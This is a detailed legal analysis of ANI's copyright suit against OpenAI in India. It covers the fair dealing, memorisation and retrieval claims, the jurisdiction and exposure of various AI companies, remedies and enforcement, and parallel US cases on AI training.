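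The amount copied is missing from this list, although Justice Bansal had cited an earlier Delhi decision that treated the amount and importance of the material taken as one of three factors, and a Madras decision that looked at quantity and quality. Developers generally copy whole articles. OpenAI stressed that ANI's text was a minuscule part of its training data. The Federation of Indian Publishers replied that the amount taken should be compared with the owner's work, not with everyone else's. The judge did not resolve this. He could have said that the amount matters less when the public never sees the copy, which is roughly what IGAP, one of the think tanks supporting OpenAI, argued.

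It is also unclear who has to prove market harm. Justice Bansal quoted a passage from *CCH* in which the Canadian court put the burden of proving fairness on the defendant, yet he held the lack of evidence of market harm against ANI. This is partly because ANI was asking for an interim injunction. At trial, OpenAI may have to produce more evidence of its own.

ANI's best ground of appeal on fairness is that OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times to license news content. ANI asks what those licences are for if training is fair dealing, and argues that a fairness test exists precisely to take account of such a licensing market. Justice Bansal recorded that ANI had raised the licences but did not discuss them under any of his three factors. Srinivas and Vinu write that he found ANI unable to show a real licensing market, but the Delhi High Court judgment contains no such finding.

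OpenAI can reply by citing *CCH* itself, where the Canadian court held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to fairness, because an owner could otherwise make any fair use unfair by offering to sell permission. A developer might also pay for things that fair dealing does not give it, such as access to a paywalled archive or the right to display extracts.

But Justice Bansal said his factors were broadly in line with Article 9 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only if they do not conflict with "a normal exploitation of the work". ANI could argue that licensing text to AI developers has become a normal way for a news agency to exploit its work. If the appeal judges give weight to the treaty, they will find the existing licences harder to ignore.

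The other grounds are less useful on fairness. Jha reports ANI's argument that the public availability of its news gives OpenAI no right to copy and store it, but Justice Bansal had already agreed that freely available articles keep their copyright. ANI also argues that an injunction covering a minuscule fraction of the training data could hardly damage AI development. That is persuasive for one news agency, but the judge was thinking about many owners at once. He believed, as Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, that developing models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources.

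### Why did the output claim fail?

ANI gave nine examples of ChatGPT's answers. Justice Bansal listed eight of the articles behind them, which ANI had published between 9 August and 30 September 2024, while OpenAI counted fourteen works in all. ANI did not dispute that training had ended in April 2022 for GPT-4 and in April 2024 for GPT-4o. Because the eight articles came out after those dates, the models could not have memorised them, and Justice Bansal inferred that ChatGPT had probably retrieved them from ANI's site.

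An answer based on retrieval can still infringe if it repeats enough of the original. The judge therefore compared the wording using the Supreme Court's test in *R.G. Anand v. Deluxe Films* (1978). Under that test, a work infringes if someone who has read both works would get an "unmistakable impression" that one copies the other. Copyright does not protect facts, and he thought the threshold for similarity was higher for news than for a song.

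ANI's counsel concentrated on the interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, who had won Olympic silver in the javelin. ANI first asked ChatGPT what she had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, and got a summary in different words. When ANI then asked for exactly what she had said, ChatGPT gave a quotation that partly matched ANI's, surrounded by its own commentary. The judge called the second request an adversarial prompt, meaning one designed to manipulate the output. He also thought that the quotation, and the right to translate it, belonged to Chopra's mother. In another example, ANI asked for its latest news and received four one-sentence updates, all worded differently from ANI's headlines.

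ANI did not argue its other examples orally or rebut OpenAI's note denying any substantial similarity in them. This made the judge's task easier than it might be in a later case.

Some of his reasoning is open to challenge. It is ordinary for a reader to ask for someone's exact words. Sudheendra uses "adversarial" for prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and contrasts them with simple requests, such as asking for a song's lyrics. ANI's prompt looks closer to a simple request. A translator can own the copyright in a translation even if someone else owns the original, so the mother's rights in her Hindi words do not determine who owns ANI's English version.

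The judge also insisted on comparing whole works, although section 14 protects "any substantial part" of a work too. Correcting these points probably wouldn't have saved the claim, because one partial quotation from a much longer article is weak evidence of substantial copying.

### What did the judge leave open?

Justice Bansal found that ANI had not shown memorisation, but he did not rule it out and left the disputed facts for trial. Ramanujan thought that ChatGPT might have memorised parts of ANI's works, and that showing them to the public would infringe copyright even if OpenAI did not intend it.

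The technical evidence in the judgment has limited bearing on news. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American case brought by authors, Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests, using the Llama model most prone to repeating its training text. Scaria cited research that tried to extract memorised images and succeeded for about 0.03% of the sample, mostly where the training data contained more than 100 copies. These figures suggest that memorisation is rare for an average work, but they are weaker evidence about a wire report that dozens of newspapers have republished.

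The judge's position on retrieval is less clear. In paragraph 84 he noted that ANI had not pleaded that retrieval infringes copyright, but in paragraph 271 he provisionally found that the retrieved answers did not infringe because they were not substantially similar. He therefore rejected the claim over these answers, provisionally, without deciding how the law treats retrieval in general.

Srinivas and Vinu expect future disputes to depend on communication to the public, another right of the owner under section 14. It covers making a work available for people to see or hear, and a claimant does not have to prove that the developer stored the work during training, which would avoid the problem of memorisation. The claimant would still have to prove similarity, because the developer must communicate the work or a substantial part of it, and a summary of the facts in new words communicates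 neither.

Retrieval seems to carry a greater risk of infringement than Sudheendra allows, at least where the answer contains long extracts. He argues that retrieval is as harmless as training, because the system converts pages into numbers that represent statistical relationships. A system may search for relevant passages that way, but it then normally gives the model the text itself, which the model can quote.

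### How could a second claimant do better?

A second claimant should start with works published before the model's training cut-off. Justice Bansal said that ANI's pleadings contained "no factual foundation" for finding infringement on the training claim, and he considered the defence only because OpenAI had admitted storing ANI's works. Another developer might admit less, so a publisher could search Common Crawl's public index for its pages, then ask the court to order the developer to disclose what it used.

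Newer models also have later training cut-offs. OpenAI blocked ANI's site only in October 2024, so a later model may have trained on the articles that were too recent for GPT-4o. ANI would have to amend its case to rely on this.

Verbatim answers would support a publisher's output claim, weaken the finding that the developer used the works only for training, and supply the connection between foreign training and Indian answers that ANI lacked. Sudheendra and Ramanujan agree that a proper test of memorisation has to isolate the model from outside sources, for example by switching off web search. The publisher should use plain prompts and repeat them, since ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question. It could include articles published after the training cut-off as a control. If the model reproduces those too, it is getting the text from somewhere other than its training.

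Long quotations would be more persuasive than ANI's examples. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, American publishers defeated an early motion to dismiss part of their case after presenting 75 examples, 50 of them allegedly verbatim.

Even if a publisher proves that the developer used pirated copies or got around a paywall, the developer might still pass the purpose test. An explanation attached to section 52(1)(a) protects the electronic storage of works for the listed purposes. It also covers incidental storage of a computer program, provided that the program "is not itself an infringing copy". ANI and its supporters argued that this condition applies to every stored work. Justice Bansal held that it applies only to computer programs, partly because of where the commas fall. On that reading, a developer could store a pirated novel and still claim to be doing research.

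A claimant could get round this by raising piracy under the fairness test. ANI had not alleged piracy, but the judge cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which an American court treated lawfully bought books differently from books taken from pirate libraries. He would probably have regarded piracy as relevant, although he did not mention it in any of his three factors.

Finally, the claimant needs evidence of harm. ANI argued that ChatGPT's search function reduced traffic to its site, but it produced no evidence of this. A stronger case would include records of cancellations, falling visits from search, or customers who had stopped buying a licence, and some reason to attribute these losses to the chatbot.

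Loss of income alone may not be enough. Sudheendra regards traffic lost to a summary of unprotected facts as legitimate competition. The American judge in *Kadrey* took a broader view and thought a flood of competing AI-generated works could count as market harm, but the plaintiffs had not proved it. Justice Bansal quoted *Kadrey* on memorisation and on the different purpose of Meta's copying, but not on market harm, so an Indian claimant with evidence can still make this argument.

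### Would a newspaper, a book publisher or a music label have the best case?

The three kinds of claimant have different strengths:

| | Newspaper | Book publisher | Music label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Needs suitable contracts with its journalists | Needs rights from the author | Usually owns recordings, but may not own lyrics |
| Works before the cut-off | Large, precisely dated archive | Most of its older titles | Most of its older songs |
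| Verbatim answers | Difficult for routine news, easier for columns | Possible for often-quoted passages | Good prospects for lyrics |
| Paywalled or pirated source | Stronger if it has a paywall | Stronger if its titles are in pirate libraries | Depends on where the developer found the song |
| Evidence of harm | Subscriptions and web traffic | Sales, especially of textbooks | Lost licence fees for lyrics or recordings |

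Publishers could find ownership harder to prove than ANI did. Under section 17, a newspaper is the first owner of a staff journalist's article only for publication in newspapers and similar periodicals. The journalist owns the other rights unless the two have agreed otherwise. A book publisher depends on its contract with the author, and since 2012 an assignment has not covered a form of exploitation that did not exist when the contract was signed, unless the contract specifically mentions it. A developer could argue that an older contract leaves the right to license AI training with the author. Publishers would be wise to sue jointly with their authors where they can.

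A music label has the best chance of proving that a model's output infringes, if it owns the lyrics. Lyrics are short and creative, and many websites carry the same words, which makes memorisation more likely. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court found that ChatGPT had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. GEMA had excluded web search from its claim, so OpenAI could not attribute the answers to retrieval. Justice Bansal distinguished the case from ANI's on these facts.

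A label whose only rights are in recordings could not rely on the copying of lyrics. It would need to show that the developer had copied the recordings themselves, perhaps to train a model that generates music. It would also face the fair dealing defence, which Parliament extended in 2012 from literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works to "any work".

A book publisher probably has the best training claim if it can prove that the developer used pirated copies, because the July reasoning is least settled on that point. Textbook publishers may also find it easier than novelists to show lost sales, since a student might use a chatbot's explanation instead of buying the book. Getting a model to repeat a long passage would be harder, as the experts in *Kadrey* found.

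A newspaper's claim to protection for its wording is weakest for routine reports, so it should base its case on columns, investigations and long features, preferably paywalled ones, and show that readers used the chatbot instead of subscribing. Retrieval may give it a better claim than training, because a newspaper's value lies in recent news. If ChatGPT gives someone in Delhi substantial extracts from this morning's paper, the newspaper can complain about an act in India without proving where OpenAI trained the model.

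## Which AI companies are exposed, and what could they lose?

ANI's suit names only OpenAI, but Justice Bansal's reasoning about access from India could apply to any foreign developer that collected text from Indian sites. A company's exposure depends partly on where it trains. The Copyright Act applies to training in India without any argument about its territorial reach. If the training happens abroad, a publisher has to rely on Justice Bansal's reasoning, and it matters whether the company's own crawler fetched pages from India or the company downloaded an archive compiled by someone else.

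Sales matter because offering a chatbot to people in Delhi gives the courts there jurisdiction under section 20, and the chatbot's answers appear in India, where the Act clearly applies. An Indian subsidiary, local staff or rented data centres add little to a training claim if the training took place in America. They become important if the publisher wins, because the court then has property it can seize and people it can order to comply.

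Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let others run the models. A developer that did only this might have no customers or income in India. A publisher could still sue it under section 62(2) in a court where the publisher does business, but might never collect anything.

The publisher might do better to sue an Indian company that runs the model. If the weights contain memorised works, downloading the weights arguably makes a copy of those works in India, and section 51 also prohibits importing infringing copies. The location of the training would then hardly matter. However, the publisher would have to prove that the weights contain its work, and Justice Bansal left the disputed facts about memorisation for trial.

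### How do the companies compare?

Developers seldom disclose where they trained a particular model, so parts of this comparison are tentative.

| Company | Training and crawling | Business in India | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains in the United States; runs its own crawler | Sells ChatGPT; office in New Delhi | Training and output claims |
| Google | Runs its own crawler; no known training of its main models in India | Subsidiary, staff, advertising sales, planned data centre | Both claims, with plenty of local assets |
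| Meta | Runs its own crawler; has published Llama weights | Subsidiary, staff; offers Meta AI in WhatsApp | Both claims, with plenty of local assets |
| Anthropic | Runs its own crawler; no known training in India | Sells Claude; Bengaluru office | Both claims, with fewer local assets |
| Microsoft | Runs Bing's crawler; trains some models and sells OpenAI's | Subsidiary, staff, data centres | Its own models and Copilot's answers |
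| Perplexity | Runs its own crawler; relies heavily on other companies' models | Sells subscriptions | Retrieval |
| DeepSeek | Trains in China; used Common Crawl for early models | Offers an app and publishes weights; no known office | Both claims, but hard to collect from |
| Sarvam AI | Trains in India | Indian company | Training claim, whatever happens in OpenAI's appeal |

OpenAI fits the July reasoning best, because the judge provisionally found that it took ANI's reports from ANI's own site. It has also become easier to reach since ANI sued. In June 2026 it appointed Prabhjeet Singh, the outgoing president of Uber India, as its first managing director for the country, Constantin reported in *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (2026). It plans to add offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru to the one in New Delhi, according to 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场*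 (2026).

One part of the July judgment could help Google less than it helped OpenAI. Justice Bansal counted ANI's failure to block OpenAI's crawler against it. But a publisher that blocks Google's main crawler disappears from Google Search, which few news sites can do without. Google has offered a separate setting for refusing Gemini training since 2023, but at its launch the setting did not cover AI features within Search. A publisher could fairly argue that it never had a free choice.

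Microsoft supplied much of the computing on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, and it sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. To hold Microsoft liable for OpenAI's training, a publisher would have to show that Microsoft took part in the copying or authorised it. Showing that it profited from the result would not be enough. For models that Microsoft trains itself, the analysis is much the same as for Google.

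A ruling on training would make little difference to Perplexity, an AI search company. Its service fetches current pages and answers questions from them, so publishers mainly object to what it retrieves and displays. Those answers reach people in India wherever the underlying models were trained.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is probably the hardest company to sue. It said it built an early model's training data from Common Crawl's archives, so a publisher might be unable to show that DeepSeek itself accessed anything from India. But DeepSeek offers its own chatbot as well as publishing weights, and Indian users could supply evidence for a claim over the chatbot's output.

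### What if the Act covered only training in India?

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, unveiled two language models in February 2026. The Delhi High Court judgment mentions it as an example of India's response to international competition in AI. Sarvam trained its models in India with the help of government-subsidised computing, so it cannot defend itself by arguing that the training happened abroad.

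Suppose Sarvam and OpenAI both copy the same newspaper article for training and sell chatbots to the same people in Delhi. If OpenAI wins its appeal, the newspaper could bring a training claim in India against Sarvam but not against OpenAI. This wouldn't affect Sarvam at first, because Justice Bansal's view of fair dealing protects both companies. But if the Division Bench accepted ANI's narrower view, Sarvam might have to buy licences or stop using the text, while OpenAI could keep using it without a licence.

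That would be an awkward result for a court that refused an injunction partly to protect Indian developers. Scaria, the adviser who thought the Act did not reach OpenAI's training, also warned that requiring licences would hold back language models developed in India. If the court agreed with him about the Act's reach but later rejected the fair dealing defence, only Indian developers would need licences.

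An Indian developer could avoid this by renting computers abroad, but not easily if it depends on the chips the government is subsidising to build a domestic industry.

Foreign companies would have a similar reason to keep training out of India. OpenAI has agreed to be the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). The plan starts at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. OpenAI could keep its territorial defence to the training claim if it used this capacity only to run finished models, but it would lose that defence for any model it trained there on stored news reports.

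Running models in India carries a smaller risk. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports that Indian customers can use OpenAI's models through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service, with requests processed in India. That presumably puts a copy of each model on computers there. If a court decided that weights containing memorised text were copies of that text, OpenAI's argument about American servers would not answer a claim over the copies in India.

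Unequal treatment isn't a decisive argument against OpenAI's reading of the Act, because copyright is territorial and companies in different countries often face different rules. Training in India could even become an advantage for Sarvam if India keeps a broad fair dealing exception and other countries require licences. The bigger difficulty is that all these companies compete for the same Indian customers, and OpenAI's reading would put the cost on those that train in India, where the government wants them to.

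### How many users do they have in India?

OpenAI said on 18 February 2026 that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT each week. India was then its second-largest market, but had overtaken the United States by early November. Singh said that the number of Indian users had doubled since January. EconoTimes points out that Singh gave neither a January figure nor a current one, so the statement doesn't establish that ChatGPT now has 200 million weekly users in India.

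Downloads are a poorer guide because they include people who tried the app once and deleted it. ChatGPT had passed 358 million cumulative downloads in India by the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from research firm Sensor Tower in Business Standard's *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2* (2026).

*India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that India has more students using ChatGPT than any other country, and that OpenAI is providing over 100,000 licences for its education version to institutions that include the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. Textbook publishers looking for evidence of lost sales might well start with these students.

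In October 2025, Google arranged for the telecoms company Jio to give eligible customers a paid Gemini plan free for eighteen months, and Anthropic said India ranked second in the world for consumer use of Claude. Neither announcement included a number of active Indian users to compare with OpenAI's.

### How much money do they make there?

Revenue is small relative to these audiences. India accounted for 16% of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 but less than 1% of in-app spending, according to the Sensor Tower figures in Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). Powered by AI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, similarly reports about 20% of downloads and 1% of purchases.

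ChatGPT's app cannot earn more in India than Indians spend in all apps combined. That total was just over 1 billion dollars in 2025, according to an April report in Business Standard (2026), and India was not among the twenty largest markets by app revenue. Spending rose to 345 million dollars in the second quarter of 2026, with nearly 240 million of that going to apps other than games. ChatGPT was among the top three apps by revenue in the first quarter, but video services and many other apps also took a share. These figures leave out subscriptions bought on the web and contracts with businesses, so OpenAI's total Indian revenue could be considerably higher.

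The share of users who pay isn't public. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a plan costing less than $5 a month. It then gave a free year of Go to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025, an offer that had ended by February 2026. The first free years ran out in November 2026, so OpenAI is only now finding out how many of these people will pay. Singh has called it a challenge to turn active users into subscribers.

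OpenAI can also earn money from people who never subscribe. In August 2026 it announced advertisements for Indian users of its free and Go plans (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

ANI offered its licence for 7.5 million dollars. To cover that at 5 dollars a month, about 125,000 people would have to subscribe for a year, or roughly one in 800 of the weekly users OpenAI counted in February. OpenAI could manage one such payment, but similar payments to hundreds of Indian publishers and record labels would be much harder to manage, at least if it had to fund them from Indian revenue.

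Announced AI investment in India is much larger than current app sales there. In October 2025, Google said it would spend 15 billion dollars over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. In December 2025, Microsoft promised 17.5 billion dollars over four years for cloud computing, AI and training in India. Much of this money will pay for services unrelated to this dispute, but a company planning to spend billions in India is unlikely to leave because of a copyright judgment for a few million dollars.

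### What could a court order after a trial?

Under section 55 of the Act, a publisher that won at trial could seek damages for its loss or an account of profits, which makes the infringer hand over what it gained. Claimants normally have to choose between the two. Under the court's 2022 rules for intellectual property cases, judges setting the amount consider lost profits, the infringer's profits, what a licence would have cost and how deliberate the infringement was.

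The price of a licence is probably the most workable way to value a training claim. A publisher may struggle to prove lost sales. An account of profits is also difficult, because if one newspaper supplied a tiny fraction of the training text, it's hard to say what share of a chatbot's earnings came from that newspaper. A developer that spends more than it earns might have no profits to hand over.

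India also has no equivalent of American statutory damages, which let a court award a set sum per work without proof of loss, so a publisher suing there over a large archive wouldn't automatically receive a large award.

OpenAI and ANI could also disagree about which losses count. OpenAI could argue that an Indian court should compensate ANI only for the use of its work in India. ANI could reply that OpenAI trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and that nobody would have sold it a training licence for India alone. The July judgment didn't need to decide this, but in a large case the answer could make the award many times larger or smaller.

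Delay could also reduce the award. Indian law generally allows three years to claim compensation for infringement. ANI sued in November 2024, less than three years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022. A publisher that sues over the same copying in December 2026 may be too late, unless it can show that the developer concealed the copying, or that the developer kept the copies or made new ones within the last three years.

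Section 58 treats infringing copies as the copyright owner's property, and a court could order a developer to delete them. Deleting files from a training collection would be fairly simple. Removing a publisher's work from a finished model is much harder, because nobody can reliably isolate the effect of one set of articles on the model's billions of parameters. The only certain method is to retrain the model without those articles. Before ordering this, a court would have to decide whether the model itself is an infringing copy, a question Justice Bansal left open.

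A court could also forbid further training on the publisher's works. Indian judges can order a company before them to act abroad, but they are cautious about doing so. In *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019), the Delhi High Court ordered platforms to remove defamatory material worldwide if it had been uploaded from India, but only to block Indian access to material uploaded elsewhere. Facebook appealed. The order for worldwide removal resembles the July reasoning because in both, the judge relied on where a chain of events began.

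Limits on answers in India would be easier to justify and to enforce. A court could order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from reproducing long passages of a publisher's work for users in India, or to exclude the publisher's site from retrieval. Such an order would not depend on the appeal about training, because the answers appear in India. The publisher would need stronger examples than ANI had.

### Why did the judge refuse an injunction in July?

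ANI wanted OpenAI to delete ANI's works before trial. OpenAI objected that deletion would give ANI the final relief it was suing for, and that American law obliged OpenAI to preserve the training data. Justice Bansal recorded the second objection but did not mention it in his reasons for refusing the injunction. Even if American law does require preservation, a court could let OpenAI keep a sealed copy as evidence and forbid it to use that copy for training.

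ANI argued that ChatGPT cost it advertising revenue and made it harder for ANI to sell its own AI summaries. The judge saw no evidence of lost income and thought money could compensate ANI if it won.

He also relied on ANI's ability to protect itself by blocking crawlers. When ANI pointed out that its subscribers published the same reports, he replied that they could block OpenAI too, and had perhaps chosen not to for commercial reasons. This answer is weak because ANI's subscribers decide how to run their own sites, and blocking a crawler today doesn't remove text that OpenAI has already stored.

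His final reason was the public interest, in which he included both ChatGPT's Indian users, many of whom don't pay, and the growth of Indian AI models. The Broadband India Forum, which supported OpenAI, had warned of "cascading effects" on other AI platforms.

The judge supported this part of his reasoning with three earlier cases about patents on medicines, but the comparison is rather loose. An injunction against a drug maker can stop patients getting a treatment, whereas an order about ANI's reports need not take ChatGPT away from anyone. OpenAI had already voluntarily blocked ANI's site from training and search, and the judgment contains no evidence that users suffered. An order requiring OpenAI to keep that block in place would have burdened it very little.

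The stronger case against an injunction is that users would lose something if OpenAI had to withdraw every model trained on ANI's text. And if ANI could get such an order before trial, so could any other publisher with similar evidence. Ramanujan, the court's other adviser, rightly limited his warning to a "blanket" injunction, and a narrow one would need a different justification.

A Division Bench that shared these doubts could also take a middle course and order OpenAI to deposit money while the case continues. In *Nokia v. Oppo* (2023), two judges of the same court ordered the phone maker Oppo to do this during a patent dispute. Oppo had previously paid Nokia for a licence, which made it easier to fix a sum. OpenAI never accepted ANI's offer, so the 7.5 million dollars is only ANI's asking price. Still, a deposit would give ANI some security without affecting users.

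### Could an Indian publisher collect the money?

An Indian court can enforce its own judgment by seizing the losing company's property in India, including bank accounts and shares. It can also order anyone who owes the company money to pay the publisher instead. For OpenAI, that might include Indian businesses with unpaid bills or a payment company holding subscription income.

However, the court has to treat companies in a group as separate. ANI's suit names OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company. A publisher with a judgment against OpenAI OpCo could go after that company's shares in an Indian subsidiary, but ordinarily could not take money from the subsidiary's bank account. The publisher also could not seize the HyperVault data centre, because it belongs to the Tata business and OpenAI is a customer there. A publisher should therefore find out which company did the copying and which receives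 the Indian income, and consider suing both.

Google, Meta and Microsoft do so much business in India that they would probably pay a final judgment without publishers having to pursue their assets. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer assets there but strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the courts. Collecting a judgment abroad is likely to matter mainly when the award is very large or the defendant has little in India.

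No treaty requires American courts to enforce Indian judgments, and each state has its own rules. In California, where OpenAI is based, a statute generally requires courts to recognise a final foreign judgment for a sum of money, even if the foreign country would not do the same for a Californian one. The statute doesn't cover orders to delete data or stop training. A publisher would have to ask a Californian court to enforce those out of courtesy to the Indian court, and would probably fail.

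OpenAI could resist even a money judgment, for example by arguing that the Delhi court lacked jurisdiction over it by American standards. Section 62(2) would not help the publisher much against that argument, because American courts do not usually accept that a claimant's own address gives a court power over a foreign defendant. The publisher would do better to rely on OpenAI's sales in Delhi and its defence of the case there on the merits. An Indian publisher therefore has good reason to prove jurisdiction under section 20 as well, even though section 62(2) is enough in India.

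OpenAI could also argue that the judgment conflicts with American public policy because training is fair use in the United States. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022), an American publisher raised a similar defence against a French award of 2 million euros for reproducing photographs of Picasso's works. A federal appeals court in California rejected the defence because it seriously doubted that American fair use would have protected him.

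That reasoning may be less favourable to an Indian publisher. In 2025 the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* found training to be fair use on the facts before them, so OpenAI could say that an Indian court had punished something American law allows. It could also argue that an American judge should be reluctant to enforce Indian rules about copying done on American servers. The publisher would have a stronger case if it had proved that the developer used pirated copies, because the judge in *Bartz* did not excuse those. A judgment about answers shown in Delhi would also be easier to enforce, because it concerns conduct in India.

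Collecting from a Chinese developer would be even harder. Chinese courts look for a treaty or reciprocity before they recognise a foreign judgment, and an Indian publisher could not count on either. If the developer had never appeared in the Delhi court, it could also object that the case was decided in its absence.

If a company ignored a judgment, a publisher could then ask an Indian court to order internet providers to block its chatbot. Indian judges regularly order providers to block websites that distribute pirated films. The judge would again have to weigh the harm to the chatbot's Indian users, and a block would not stop anyone who had already downloaded the model's weights from running it.

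## Could Indian publishers sue in other countries instead?

If the Delhi judges decide that the Copyright Act does not apply to training abroad, an Indian publisher could still sue where the training happened, which for OpenAI is the United States. OpenAI would find it hard to object to that venue, because it argued in Ontario that a similar suit by Canadian newspapers belonged in an American court, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

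American copyright law clearly applies to copying on American servers. It also protects Indian works, because India and the United States both belong to the Berne Convention. A judgment would bind OpenAI in the United States, so the publisher wouldn't have to ask a Californian court to enforce an Indian order. The problems are registration, fair use and, for most publishers, the cost.

### Does an Indian work need American registration?

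Under American law, only the owner of a "United States work" must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement. A novel first published in Delhi is not a United States work, so its publisher can sue without registering it.

The position of news websites is less certain, because a page goes online in Delhi and New York at the same moment. In *Moberg v. 33T* (2009), a Delaware judge held that posting photographs on a German website did not publish them simultaneously in the United States. A Florida judge disagreed about online publication in *Kernel Records v. Mosley* (2011). Even if the Florida judge was right, a work published simultaneously in the United States and another treaty country counts as American only if the other country protects it for at least as long. India generally protects written works for 60 years after the author's death and the United States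 for 70, so an Indian publisher has a good argument that its pages are not American works. OpenAI could reply that the pages also appeared in Germany, where the term is 70 years.

Registration matters more when the court sets damages. An owner who registered in time can choose statutory damages, which ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 1,000 registered books, that means at least $750,000 without proof of loss. The owner of 1,000 unregistered books would have to prove what it lost or what OpenAI gained, which is as difficult in California as in Delhi. The owner also could not recover its lawyers' fees, although the court could order it to pay OpenAI's if it lost.

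This rule applies to foreign owners too, and registering after the copying has begun doesn't satisfy it. Registration is still worthwhile for future work. In 2024 the Copyright Office began letting news websites register a month of updates together for $95.

An owner without registrations has one other way to claim fixed damages. Section 1202 of the American statute prohibits removing an author's name, a title or a copyright notice from a work to conceal infringement, and a court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. The Intercept, an American news site, accused OpenAI of stripping these details from its articles while preparing training data, and its claim survived an early motion to dismiss. Another New York judge dismissed a similar claim by Raw Story because that publisher had not shown a concrete injury. An Indian newspaper could bring the same kind of claim, but it might not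 succeed.

Indian newspapers may also have trouble proving that they own their articles. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), Russian publishers sued a New York newspaper that had copied their stories. The appeals court used Russian law to decide who owned the articles and American law to decide whether the copying infringed. Russian law gave news agencies ownership of their employees' articles but did not give newspapers the same rights, so Itar-Tass could sue over the text and the newspapers generally could not. Section 17 of India's Copyright Act also limits a newspaper's rights in its staff's work unless their contracts give it more. ANI, which relies on contracts with its journalists, might again be better placed to sue than the newspapers that buy its reports.

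### Would training count as fair use?

American fair use depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to books and differed on piracy.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books and to scan printed books it had bought, but not to download pirated books to build a permanent library. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered those downloads together with their eventual use in training and ruled for Meta.

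Judge Chhabria stressed that his ruling was narrow. SpaceDaily quotes him as saying the authors "made the wrong arguments" and had not developed the evidence for the right one, about competition from AI-generated books. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, pointing to the conflicting decisions.

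A more recent ruling favours copyright owners. Ross Intelligence used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to train a rival legal search tool. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court on both points. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) sides with rights holders and expects the reasoning to spread.

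It is unclear how far the ruling will reach. The judges stressed that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross copied a competitor's material to build a substitute for the competitor's product. ANI could make a similar argument about its own AI news summaries, but ChatGPT has many other uses.

An Indian publisher would also have little choice about which court's precedents apply. It could sue OpenAI in Delaware, where the company is incorporated and the Third Circuit's decisions are binding. But the federal courts have gathered the copyright suits against OpenAI before one judge in New York, who would probably receive the new case too and would follow the precedents of his own appeals court. The US government took OpenAI's side in one of those suits, brought by the New York Times, in September 2026, according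 to AFP's *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026), but the judge is free to disagree with the government.

With no evidence of memorised text or lost sales, ANI would probably lose its training claim in America too. A book publisher with proof of piracy would have a much better case, and might not need to prove which model learned from its books. In June 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let Strike 3 Holdings, a maker of pornographic films, proceed with claims that Meta had downloaded its films through torrents, in which users pass parts of a file to each other. Meta argued that Strike 3 had to link the films to specific AI models, but the judge noted that the alleged infringement was the torrenting itself, according to MLex's *US judge sustains claims that Meta pirated pornographic content for AI* (2026).

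### Did Indian books qualify for the *Bartz* settlement?

Some Indian books could qualify for a share of Anthropic's settlement, but only if someone had registered them in the United States. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle the piracy claims. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) links the payment to the judge's finding that Anthropic had stored over 7 million pirated books. The settlement covered only about 480,000 of them, at roughly 3,000 dollars each before lawyers' fees.

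The author's nationality and the place of publication did not matter. A book had to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and be in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded. The owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

An Indian novel with an American edition could easily meet these conditions, although the American publisher might hold the rights and receive part of the payment. A Hindi novel or a school textbook sold only in India would normally not meet them, because its publisher had no reason to register it. The settlement did not cover news articles.

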